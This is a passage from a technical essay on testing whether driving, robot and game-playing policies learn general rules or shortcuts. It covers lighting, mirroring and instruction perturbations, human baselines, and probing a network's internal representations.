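| OpenVLA-OFT | 60.5% | 28.6% | 2.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.0% | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA | about 68% | about 68% | about 68% |

A tester who used only mild blur would have judged the three policies roughly equal. Strong blur separates them completely, but it may also remove information that even a sound rule needs. TBD-VLA's result suggests that enough information remained, at least for a policy with its design.

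To avoid mild tests, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of several common policies could solve, which helped reduce the candidates from 14,000 to 10,030. The benchmark now distinguishes better between policies, but its scores depend partly on which policies the team used for the selection, and they can't be read as success rates for a typical change of lighting.

### Inputs that the test leaves alone

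A policy can pass a test on altered images by relying on another input. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger found that several of the best driving networks for the CARLA simulator relied on target points. The networks received these map positions alongside sensor data. The points marked the route and lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. The networks learned by copying a human-designed program that always drove through the points, so steering towards the next one was a reliable shortcut.

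Jaeger and colleagues trained one network with target points and another with commands such as "turn right", which contain no positions. The first completed 84 per cent of its routes on average and the second 56 per cent. When they forced cars that used target points out of their lane, the networks steered towards the nearest point, which brought the cars back to the lane centre. This shortcut caused harm when the next point lay beyond a bend, because the car then cut the corner into the oncoming lane. In one such case, the network's own map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path still followed the target point.

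Darkening, inverting or retexturing the camera image doesn't move the target points, so a policy that reads the image poorly can still steer back to the lane centre by following them. The mirror test doesn't expose this shortcut either, because the tester has to mirror the target points along with the image, and they stay in the centre of the mirrored lane.

A tester can check whether the network follows the lane or the target point by moving the point and leaving the images unchanged. Suppose the point is 30 m ahead on a road without junctions, and the tester shifts it 1 m to the left. A network that follows the lane should hold its course, while one that steers toward the point will turn by about 1/30 = 0.033 rad, or 2 degrees, and end up 1 m off centre. The test is less clear near a junction, where the network should use the point to choose a direction.

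Changing the network's design reduced the problem. The original design averaged its visual features over the whole scene, which discarded their positions. When Jaeger and colleagues kept the positions, route completion rose to 93 per cent and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated views to the training data lowered the collisions to 0.10. But the problem persisted in later systems. *LEAD* (2025) describes a policy that steered aggressively towards a target point in the next lane and did not respond to hazards on the way. It was changed to receive three points of the route instead of one. The tester must also choose points the same way as in training, since *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that a popular driving benchmark can choose them differently.

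### Lighting and the wrist camera

Many robot arms have one camera that views the whole scene and another on the wrist. *LIBERO-Plus* shows how the wrist camera can complicate a lighting test. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies on tasks with new light colours, directions, highlights and shadows, with new textures on the walls and table, and with reworded instructions. They reported success rates in per cent.

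| Policy | Original | Lighting | Background | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| The same, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 |
| The same, trained on all task sets together | 97.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 80.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| π₀-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 63.3 |
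| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 67.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 44.2 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

Several policies lost only about ten points under new lighting. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When both cameras' images were black, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were relying on the images rather than just repeating memorised movements. When only the scene camera's images were black, three policies still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of runs. Fei and colleagues conclude that the wrist camera made the policies robust to lighting, because its close-up view of the object and gripper changes less than the scene camera's view.

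The black frames show that the wrist view is often enough for the task, but not that new lighting affects that view less. The first two rows of the table support the second claim more directly. Without a wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT lost 27 points under new lighting instead of 11, while its background score hardly differed. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Fei and colleagues trained the version without the camera themselves but used a released model for the version with it. The camera also can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which also lack a wrist view, lost between 50 and 72 points.

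Jiang and colleagues found a similar dependence in their own policies. Blacking out the wrist camera lowered success by 56 points, and making the target appear 10 cm out of place in that camera alone lowered it by 33. A tester with a two-camera policy should therefore alter each camera's images separately. A high overall score under new lighting is still useful to the robot's owner, but it doesn't show that the policy can interpret the scene camera's images in that lighting.

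### Rewording and ignored instructions

Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25 points on average, less than any other change except a new background. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed in the set of tasks about picking up different objects and dropped by a large amount only in the set of long tasks. The relatively small drop from rewording therefore may not reflect an ability to understand different phrasings.

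They then named a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the policies usually carried out the original task. One policy picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter. The scene alone had been enough to identify the task, so the policies had little need for the instruction. Rewording it therefore had little effect on them, just as darkness has no effect on a policy that always makes the same turn, and both pass their tests.

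"Ignoring" may be slightly too strong. In *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success under three kinds of change to the instruction, including paraphrases and typing errors. When Chen and colleagues added competing content to the instruction, it kept 0.4 per cent. The text therefore affected the policy's behaviour, even if it did not reliably determine the target.

Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have since risen. The best overall score in the original study was 69.6 per cent, or 79.5 with training on altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0 per cent, *StellaVLA* (2026) 85.1 and *ΔWAM* (2026) 87.8. A policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached 98.3 per cent under new lighting and 93.3 with new backgrounds. *CogACT2* (2026) lists 96.2 and 94.1 for π₀.₅ in the same categories. *StellaVLA* describes both categories as nearly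 saturated, so they now do little to distinguish between good policies.

Scores on reworded instructions have hardly changed. The best in the table above is 83.6 per cent, and the scores in these 2026 papers lie between 80 and 86. A higher score would be ambiguous, since a policy that doesn't use its instructions could also improve by getting better at the usual task. *RoboSeed* reports 83.9 per cent but warns that its results don't demonstrate an understanding of all variations in language.

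### Requiring a change as well as stability

The remedy for ignored inputs is to pair each alteration that should leave the action alone with one that should change it. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, turned this into a score. Let R be the size of the policy's response to changes that don't matter, such as a distracting object away from the arm's path. Let S be the share of the required response that the policy makes when a change does matter, such as a new target. Both run from 0 to 1, and

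score = 2S(1 − R)/(S + 1 − R)

A policy with R = 0.2 and S = 0.7 scores 0.75. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0, which would be perfect in an invariance test, but its S is also 0, so its score is 0.

PerturBot trains robot policies with distracting objects added to the wrist camera's images, more detailed task descriptions, and relabelled pieces of random and failed movements. Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on a real robot, in 50 trials of each kind. The numbers are percentages of trials.

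| Policy | Took the distracting object | Took the instructed object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68 | 88 | 82 |
| No wrist camera | 12 | 48 | 88 |
| PerturBot | 20 | 90 | 24 |

Without the wrist camera, the robot found the right object less than half the time (second column). Removing the camera looks like the best solution only if the first column is considered alone.

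PerturBot's training included distracting objects in the wrist view, the same kind of alteration as the test, so augmentation alone could have produced its low figure in the first column. But the policy still took the instructed object in 90 per cent of trials, so it had not simply learned to ignore the wrist camera.

Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success in avoiding these shortcuts on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success and 0.44 for stability alone (1 − R). The policies came from 12 training methods with three runs each, so they are not 36 independent cases.

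### Why several rules pass every test

Liu and colleagues also explain why more data of the same kind may leave a shortcut in place. Let I stand for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(decision; evidence | shortcut) = I(decision; evidence) − overlap

The left side is the information that the proper evidence adds once the shortcut cue is known. The overlap is the part of that evidence's information that the cue also carries. When the left side is zero, a policy that uses only the shortcut can match the demonstrations as well as one that uses the proper evidence.

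This can happen in two ways. The cue may carry all the information in the evidence, as when a hedge always stands three metres from the lane centre. Or the decision may never vary, as on the anticlockwise circle, so the policy doesn't need the evidence. Adding more laps of the same road doesn't change either situation. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, doubling the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 raised the success rate of ordinary training from 42 to 48 per cent, but the robot still lifted after 80 per cent of empty grasps, down from 82.

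More test runs also cannot separate two rules that agree on every altered image, as the lane and hedge rules do when the hedge stays at the same distance. In *LIBERO-Plus*, for example, adding unfamiliar objects to the table barely affected five of the policies. This would happen if a policy recognised the target and reached for it, but also if it reached for the place where the target usually stands. Moving the target separates these two rules, and success dropped sharply when it was moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned positions rather than objects. Part of the drop could also come from the arm having to make unfamiliar movements. Putting a different object in the target's usual place would help to check this.

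Recombining familiar objects and movements can also show which rule a policy follows. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained three policies on a real robot to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. All three were almost perfect at both tasks. A policy could succeed by following the verb or by attaching one movement to each object. The team then swapped the pairs and asked the robot to rotate the banana. Two policies, π₀.₅ and OTTER, failed to transfer the skill. The third, which the team had designed to process the object's location and the required skill separately, transferred it reliably. Both objects and both movements were familiar, so a new object or an unknown verb can't explain the failures.

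The evidence ratio helps to choose the next test. Suppose that after many passes only the lane-keeping law and the target-point shortcut remain, at even odds. Ten more night drives would leave the odds unchanged if both kinds of network would complete them equally often. But if a network with the law would pass the shifted-point test with probability 0.8, and a network with the shortcut would pass it with probability 0.05, a single pass gives a ratio of 16 and raises the probability of the law from 50 to 94 per cent.

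Some rules may give the same output for every input within the tester's stated range of conditions. No driving test in that range can tell them apart, although inspecting the network's internals sometimes can. Which rule the network uses affects its driving only outside that range.

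## What a failure shows

A network that steers badly on a night-time frame may have learned a shortcut that doesn't work in the dark. Or it may have learned the general rule for lane keeping but failed to detect the lane in the dark. Either would produce a wrong steering angle, so a failed night test doesn't by itself show that the network hasn't learned the rule.

### Reading the image and choosing the action

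To see why the two cases look alike, split the policy into two stages. A reading stage h turns the image x into features, such as the lateral offset and heading error, and an action stage g turns those features into a steering angle:

policy(x) = g(h(x))

Take the car from the first example, 0.5 m left of the centre and pointing 0.04 rad to the left. The law gives −0.07 rad, but suppose the network returns −0.014 rad at night. The reading stage may have reported only a fifth of each error, to which the action stage applied the correct gains:

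−(0.1 × 0.1) − (0.5 × 0.008) = −0.014

Or the reading stage may have reported both errors correctly, and the action stage applied a fifth of each gain:

−(0.02 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.04) = −0.014

A policy that steers too little at night could have learned a weak gain, meaning it turns the wheel too little for a given reading of the road. This could happen if the night recordings were made only on motorways, where drivers steer gently. The policy could also have the right gain but produce too small a reading in the dark. More night frames won't separate the two explanations, because the steering angle depends only on the product of the gain and the reading.

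Restoring one feature at a time can help show which stage failed. The tester brightens the lane lines in the night frame to their daytime level and leaves everything else dark. If the steering returns to −0.07 rad, the reading stage was at fault. If it stays at −0.014 rad, the action stage is the more likely cause. Pretrained features improved performance at night, which suggests that the reading stage was at fault in those networks, but the action stage can also fail when its inputs are perfect, as an experiment on Atari games shows below.

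### Causes of a false failure

A false failure is a failed test although the network contains the general rule. The table gives five causes and a check for each.

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The features are no longer visible | Noise hides a worn lane line | Ask people or a separate lane detector to mark the lane in the altered frames |
| The alteration leaves artefacts | An image generator smears the road surface | Run the same software without the intended change |
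| The tester predicted the wrong action | The camera is off-centre, so flipping the frame moves the car in its lane | Recalculate the angle from the car's true position in the altered scene |
| The task became harder | Rain reduces the tyres' grip | Let a handwritten controller that knows the car's exact position drive the altered route |
| The rule has a limited range | The network needs pale lines on a dark road | Compare the alteration with the stated range, then increase its strength in steps |

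The visibility check can only rule out a frame as evidence against the network, which it does when nobody can find the lane. If people can find it, the information is in the frame, but the network's reading stage may still be unable to use it.

A tester can check a day-to-night generator for artefacts by having it turn a daytime frame into another daytime frame. A network that fails on the result is reacting to artefacts from the generator. The equivalent check for mirroring doesn't work, because flipping a frame twice restores the original pixels exactly.

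Artefacts can also arise without images. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents on lists of objects and their positions. Shuffling the list does not change the scene, but it reduced the performance of agents with a simple fully connected network by 85 to 93 per cent. Each place in the list had its own weights, so after the shuffle the network treated one object's position as another's. This failure does not show how the agents play when the list is in order.

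When the changed conditions also make the task harder, the handwritten controller gives a rough estimate of how much of the network's loss is due to the added difficulty. If the controller completes 100 of 100 laps in the dry and 80 in the rain, while the network drops from 100 to 60, the weather alone could account for about half of the network's lost laps.

### The form of the error

The steering angles give more evidence than the pass-or-fail verdict, because four kinds of error look quite different on a plot of the network's steering against the predicted steering.

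| Form of the error | On the plot | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled down | A clean line with a slope between 0 and 1 | Weak features, or a mixture of the rule and a habit |
| Noisy | Points scattered around the correct line | Features that are hard to read |
| Constant | A flat line | Features lost completely, or a habit |
| Wrong in the direction a shortcut predicts | A clean line that matches the shortcut's angles | The shortcut |

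Scaling down can even be the best response to a poor image. Suppose the car's offset varies around zero with a standard deviation σ, and the reading stage adds an independent error with a standard deviation τ. If both follow a Gaussian distribution, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is

estimated offset = reading × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

When σ and τ are both 0.3 m, the best estimate is half the reading, so a network trained partly on dark, noisy frames could learn to halve its corrections on those frames.

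The car may still leave the road on a curve. If both gains fall to a quarter, the damped-spring equation from the first section predicts that the car still returns to the centre of a straight road, but less smoothly. At 10 m/s, with 2.7 m between the axles, a car that starts parallel to the lane and 1 m to the left swings 0.18 m past the centre with the full gains and 0.46 m with a quarter of them. On the 50 m circle, the car settles about half a metre outside the lane centre with the full gains, but 2.2 m outside with a quarter of them, which is beyond the edge of most lanes. A closed-loop test would record a complete failure, although the network still steers in the right direction and in proportion to the error.

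For noisy steering, the tester can make 25 copies of a frame, add different random noise to each and average the resulting angles. If individual angles scatter by 2 degrees, the average should scatter by only 0.4 degrees. An average close to the predicted angle suggests that the policy still follows the rule and that the noise came from the reading of the frame. If the average is far from the predicted angle, something besides random error is wrong.

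A constant angle is harder to interpret. When an image contains no useful information, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average angle from its training data. On roads with equal numbers of left and right bends, this average is near zero, so a network that cannot detect the lane drives straight on. On the anticlockwise circle, the average is +0.054 rad, which is also the correct angle, so a network that cannot detect the lane at all would still appear to pass. If the network responds to the car's offset in ordinary daytime frames and returns a constant only at night, it is not simply a constant-turn policy.

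The strongest evidence of a shortcut is a precise error that the tester predicted. Suppose the tester shifts the roadside hedges 0.5 m to the right in the image and leaves the lane alone. With a gain of 0.1 rad per metre, a network that steers by the hedges should steer a further 0.05 rad to the right. If the shift had instead disrupted the reading stage, and the steering changes were spread evenly from 0.2 rad left to 0.2 rad right, only 5 per cent would fall within 0.01 rad of that prediction. If the errors matched the predictions for several shifts of different sizes, coincidence would be very unlikely.

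The agent that ran skilfully past its coin and the robot arm that carried out the wrong instruction both made errors of this kind. They acted competently but towards another goal, which is hard to explain by poor vision. A success rate alone can't identify such errors. For example, the symmetric network's score of zero in mirrored scenes doesn't show whether the arm reached for the old side of the table, narrowly missed on the new side or never moved. Testers should therefore also record the paths taken.

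### Atari games made simpler

The study that froze the opponent in Pong, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), also addressed the possibility that an altered task is simply harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues point out that most robustness tests make a task more complex, and that people struggle with such tests too. They instead simplified the games. Their evaluation covered 32 variants of 17 Atari games, and the agents had trained only on the originals. In one variant, the player must cross a road where the cars no longer move.

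Agents trained with a range of deep learning algorithms lost much of their performance on the simplified games. In Pong with the opponent frozen, IMPALA kept about 90 per cent of its original performance, measured from the worst possible score of −21, while the other five algorithms kept between 8 and 31 per cent. Agents with object-based inputs also lost performance, though less overall than agents that worked from the screen image.

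To check that the variants were no harder, the team recruited 160 people and analysed the results of 128. Each person played the original game and then a variant, and as a group they did not show the agents' drop in performance. This comparison measures the change between two versions, so it doesn't depend on how good the players were. That is an advantage because *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that the usual human scores for these games underestimate what people can achieve.

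However, the people had an advantage because they all played the original first and could improve with practice, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Suppose a variant lowers a player's score by 10 per cent, but practice on the original raises it by 20 per cent. The player then scores 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much on the variant, so the variant looks easier. Having half the players start with the variant would have separated the two effects. The sample instructions also told players what had changed, which the agents could not learn. These advantages probably matter little for a frozen opponent, because the simplification is obvious, but they matter more for variants that a player has to work out.

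### From "easier for people" to "shortcut"

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts. The human results support one step of this argument, that people who understand the game can still play the variant. The results make it unlikely that the agents failed because the task was harder, and they show that people could still see the necessary information. They don't show that the network could extract that information, or that its rule was supposed to cover the variant.

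A low score on the road with stationary cars has several possible explanations. The agent might have learned to wait until the car ahead has passed, in which case it would wait forever behind a car that never moves. This could be called either a shortcut or a sound rule with a limited range, since waiting for traffic is sensible on the original road. The stationary cars could also have disrupted the stage of the network that reads the frames, because Atari agents usually receive several successive frames at once, and in training the cars had always moved between them.

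Failure against a frozen opponent in Pong is easier to interpret, because it is what we would expect if the agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle. A tester could check this further by recording the position of the agent's paddle. If the agent follows its opponent, its paddle should tend to stay level with the frozen one wherever the ball goes.

### Exact positions and the wrong actions

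Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues removed the reading stage by taking the objects' positions directly from the game's memory, so the agents had exact information in both the original games and the variants. Some agents received absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. Others received relative coordinates, measured from an important object, usually the player's own character. The team trained the agents on 13 games and tested them without further training.

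One test shifted the whole game on the screen without cutting anything off. The other used simplified and altered games from the collection used in the 2025 study. Each test covered ten games, and the table shows the percentage loss in performance.

| Agent | Shifted screen | Altered games |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, absolute coordinates | 44 | 62 |
| Fully connected network, relative coordinates | 5 | 7 |
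| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 50 | 30 |
| Transformer, relative coordinates | about 1 | 4 |
| Convolutional network, screen image | 88 | 7 |

Agents that received exact positions still had losses of 62 and 30 per cent, so the failure was in their action stage, not their vision. The cause may have been absolute coordinates rather than a misleading object like the opponent's paddle. Derstroff and colleagues explain that in absolute coordinates, a reward just to the right of the player is a different input at every place on the screen. The agent has to learn the same response again at each place, and it has no reliable response at places it rarely visited. In relative coordinates all these situations are identical, so a single response covers them.

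The agents with absolute coordinates had thus learned correct responses for a scattered set of positions, which is something between a shortcut and a general rule. A lane-following network could do the same if its recordings contained many small offsets but few large ones. Its errors would then depend more on the car's position than on the lighting, and the tester can check this by plotting the errors against the offset.

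The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the 2025 study. Agents that used the screen image lost only 7 per cent on the altered games, less than the agents with absolute coordinates. The choice of games and variants may explain part of this, and the averaging may explain another part. Derstroff and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of extreme values. If two of ten games fell to zero and the other eight kept their full scores, this average would still be 100 per cent. It describes a typical game well but can hide the few collapses that a search for shortcuts is meant to find. The same agents lost 88 per cent when the screen shifted, so their small loss on the altered games does not show that they are robust in general.

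### What people bring to a game

People also come to a video game with years of other experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. In their game, a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, and takes a key to a door. The researchers changed the drawings but kept the layout, the rewards and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, so practice on one version couldn't affect the results on another.

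| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder textured differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Real objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
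| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Reversing the arrow keys and turning the whole picture by 90 degrees each raised the time to about 3 minutes. General abilities were the same in every group, but people played badly when the pictures no longer matched what they already knew.

Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar alterations. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces the character could use did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. The only alteration that slowed it was giving every platform and ladder a different texture, which roughly doubled the number of actions it needed. The agent learned each version from the beginning, so these results don't show that it was more robust than people. A policy trained on the original drawings and then tested on new ones might well have failed.

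The experiment supports an objection to judging a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. A stationary opponent is easier for a person who already knows that the aim is to hit a ball past someone. An agent that has only played the original Pong lacks this knowledge, and little in its training data favored relying on the ball over the opponent's paddle. Comparing its result with a person's is therefore weak evidence of which learns better from the same experience.

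The objection is weaker against the claim that the agent used a shortcut, because that claim is about the rule the agent learned. A policy that depends on a moving opponent has the same weakness whether its data or its learning algorithm caused it.

People's knowledge can act as a shortcut too. In another of the games, a robot character could walk straight to a princess, but the screen also contained hidden rewards. All of the players, about 30 people, assumed the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

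### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A fluent speaker may lose track of a long, tangled sentence because of limited memory, despite knowing the grammar. In a driving policy, the lane-keeping law would be the competence, and a camera that can't pick out the lines at night would be a constraint on performance.

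Two examples show how psychologists tell whether a failure reflects a missing ability or has another cause. Babies may drop their toys because they don't understand gravity, or just because they have poor control of their hands. Researchers found that babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable, so researchers taught one chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so the failure to speak probably did reflect a missing ability.

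Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it while people see no difference. When researchers made the networks view images through a model of the human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made a cat look more like a dog to people.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks label some patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's labels agreed with it more often than chance. A later reanalysis, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement much weaker than the original study had suggested, though still above chance.
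- **Adapt the task to each.** People's recognition of an object drops suddenly when the visible piece of a photograph becomes too small, while a network's declined gradually. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

Some differences remain after these adjustments. Nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they could learn other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. Sharper eyesight and a different choice of answers can't explain people's advantage on the same-shape task, and Firestone accepts that people and those networks really differ in ability.

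A tester can apply the second recommendation to steering by showing drivers the exact frames the network receives, cropped and shrunk to the same size, and asking for a steering angle. If the drivers also do badly, the problem is in the frames. A tester can also remove the suspected constraint and test again, as with the infants. Restoring the lane lines in a night frame is one way to do this. Another is to give the policy a little more training, as when five extra demonstrations revealed what the symmetric robot policy had already learned.

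The distinction between a missing rule and a limit on performance can become an excuse if testers put every failure down to the limit. To prevent this, the tester should name the constraint, predict how the network will behave once it is removed, and accept that the rule is probably missing if the network still fails. The car's owner needs to know about the failure in either case, because a network that has a perfect steering rule but can't find the lane at night is still unsafe at night.

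### Faces in photographic negatives

Testers can easily overestimate how well people handle altered images. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. It argues that researchers examine the machine's score far more critically than the human one.

People handle inverted contrast well in some images and badly in others. In the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, they read colour-inverted traffic signs almost perfectly, but people are bad at recognising faces in photographic negatives. *Misaligned and Polarity-Reversed Faces Determine Face-specific Capacity Limits* describes this difficulty with faces as a consistent finding across many kinds of experiment, with three competing explanations. Reversing the contrast may spoil the shading that reveals a face's three-dimensional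 shape, disturb people's sense of the distances between features, or change the apparent colouring of the skin. More recent evidence favours the last explanation.

A photographic negative of a face keeps the outlines in their usual places, as an inverted road image keeps the lane edges. Skin colouring is a reliable cue to identity in ordinary light, much as pale paint is a reliable cue to the lane. A person who fails to recognise a friend in a negative hasn't forgotten the friend's face and doesn't usually rely on a harmful shortcut.

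*Natural Contrast Statistics Facilitate Human Face Categorization* measured a related effect in brain activity, using electrodes on the scalp. As contrast increased, the response that distinguishes faces from other objects first appeared at 5.1 per cent contrast for normal pictures and 10.8 per cent for negatives. It reached its full-contrast level at 22.6 per cent for normal pictures and 69 per cent for negatives. Someone testing only at 30 per cent would therefore find a full response to normal faces and a reduced one to negatives, and might conclude that the brain handles negatives badly. At 80 per cent, the response to negatives would have reached its own full level. This is a good reason to test a steering network on inverted frames at several contrast levels.

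*Reversing the Luminance Polarity of Control Faces* (Webb, 2021) reports that negative faces sometimes stand out more than normal ones even though they are harder to recognise. The same could happen with lane lines, so a person who sees the lines clearly in an altered frame may still be unable to steer by them. The human baseline for a steering test therefore has to come from people steering on the same altered frames that the network receives.

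## Checking the answer inside the network

A network that steers too little at night may have estimated the car's position wrongly or responded too weakly to a correct estimate, and the steering angle alone isn't enough to tell which. A tester who can read the network's activations can distinguish the two by finding where the network represents the car's lateral offset, checking whether that representation is accurate on the altered frames, and changing it to see how the steering responds.

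### The procedure for lane offset

An activation is the number that one unit of a network produces for a given frame. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some quantity from the activations of one layer. The usual choice is a weighted sum,

estimated offset = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them and b is a constant. The tester freezes the network, runs it on daytime frames for which the car's true offset is known, and chooses w and b to make the squared error as small as possible. The frames should cover many positions in the lane, and the tester should check the probe on roads that played no part in the fitting. A second probe for the heading error needs the same steps.

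The tester then applies both probes to the altered frames without refitting the probes. Readings from night-time frames should match the daytime readings for the same position. Readings from mirrored frames should change sign, so a frame taken 0.5 m left of the centre should give −0.5 m once flipped.

The last step is to change the represented offset and let the rest of the network finish its calculation. The smallest change that raises the probe's reading by d metres is

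new a = a + d × w/|w|²

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The lane-keeping law predicts that the steering will change by −k₁ × d. With a gain of 0.1 rad per metre, raising the represented offset by 0.5 m should turn the steering 0.05 rad further to the right. The network's gain may differ from the textbook value, so the tester should measure it first by shifting the car sideways in daytime frames.

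This step needs two controls. The first is a random change of the same length, which should barely affect the steering. The second is a check of the heading probe, because its weights can overlap with those of the offset probe. If an edit meant to add 0.5 m of offset also adds 0.04 rad of heading error, the predicted steering change under the law is −0.05 − 0.02 = −0.07 rad, and a tester who overlooked the heading would overestimate the offset gain by 40 per cent.

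For the car that was 0.5 m left of the centre and pointing 0.04 rad to the left, the network returned −0.014 rad at night instead of −0.07. If the offset probe reads 0.1 m and raising the represented offset by 0.4 m changes the steering by −0.04 rad, the gain is correct and the network's position estimate is wrong. If the probe reads 0.5 m and the same edit changes the steering by only −0.008 rad, the position estimate is correct and the gain is too low.

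### Four possible outcomes

In the next table, "steering follows the offset" means that editing the network's representation of the offset on an altered frame changes the steering by the predicted amount.

| Probe still reads the offset | Steering follows the offset | Perception | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Works for the offset | Works for the offset; if the steering is still wrong, check the heading error and the bend |
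| Yes | No | Works for the offset | The network doesn't steer by this reading, so it may be using another cue or a habit |
| No | Yes | Fails | Works, so a failed driving test was a false failure |
| No | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the network may represent the offset differently at night, in a way that a daytime probe misses. The tester can fit a new probe on some of the night frames and repeat both tests on the others. If the new probe reads the offset and edits made with it change the steering as predicted, the network has a separate representation for night.

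A network could pass both checks while measuring its offset from a hedge instead of the lane, since the probe would still find an offset and editing it would still change the steering. To find out which one the network uses, the tester can repeat the test in which the hedges move 0.5 m to the right in the image, this time reading the probe. If the reading rises by 0.5 m, the network was measuring from the hedges.

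### Readable without being used

A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fitted probes to the robot policy π₀.₅ and to a copy with untrained weights. The probes had to recognise facts about a real arm's situation, such as the direction it was moving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.998 on the trained vision-language part and 0.87 on the untrained one, because random weights still pass on much of the information in the camera image and joint readings. In the part that produces the movements, the untrained score fell to 0.51. A tester should therefore fit the same offset probe to an untrained copy of the lane-following network and compare the two scores.

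Even a large gap between the copies does not show whether the steering depends on the offset. The network may have computed the offset for some other purpose, or a stronger cue may override it.

Importance maps have a similar weakness. The Pong agents' maps highlighted a ball that the agents hardly used. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes two further problems with these maps in driving networks. A map of important pixels can't easily show features such as lighting or weather, which have no single place in the picture. In one of the networks, the convolutional layers also produced high importance near the image centre, which could hide the real signal. Bojarski and colleagues therefore did well to check their PilotNet map by shifting the highlighted pixels.

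### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the full procedure. It examines a network that learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the two, always guessing "cheese" predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula using three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the choice depended partly on the layout.

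The team then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels influence the choice mainly through the cheese's position, although the 11 per cent shows that they carry something else too.

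Next they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen position, to a high value. The network often went to that position and ignored the real cheese, so it had a working mechanism for going to the cheese. A tester who had only watched it walk past the cheese to the corner might have concluded that it had learned only to go to the corner.

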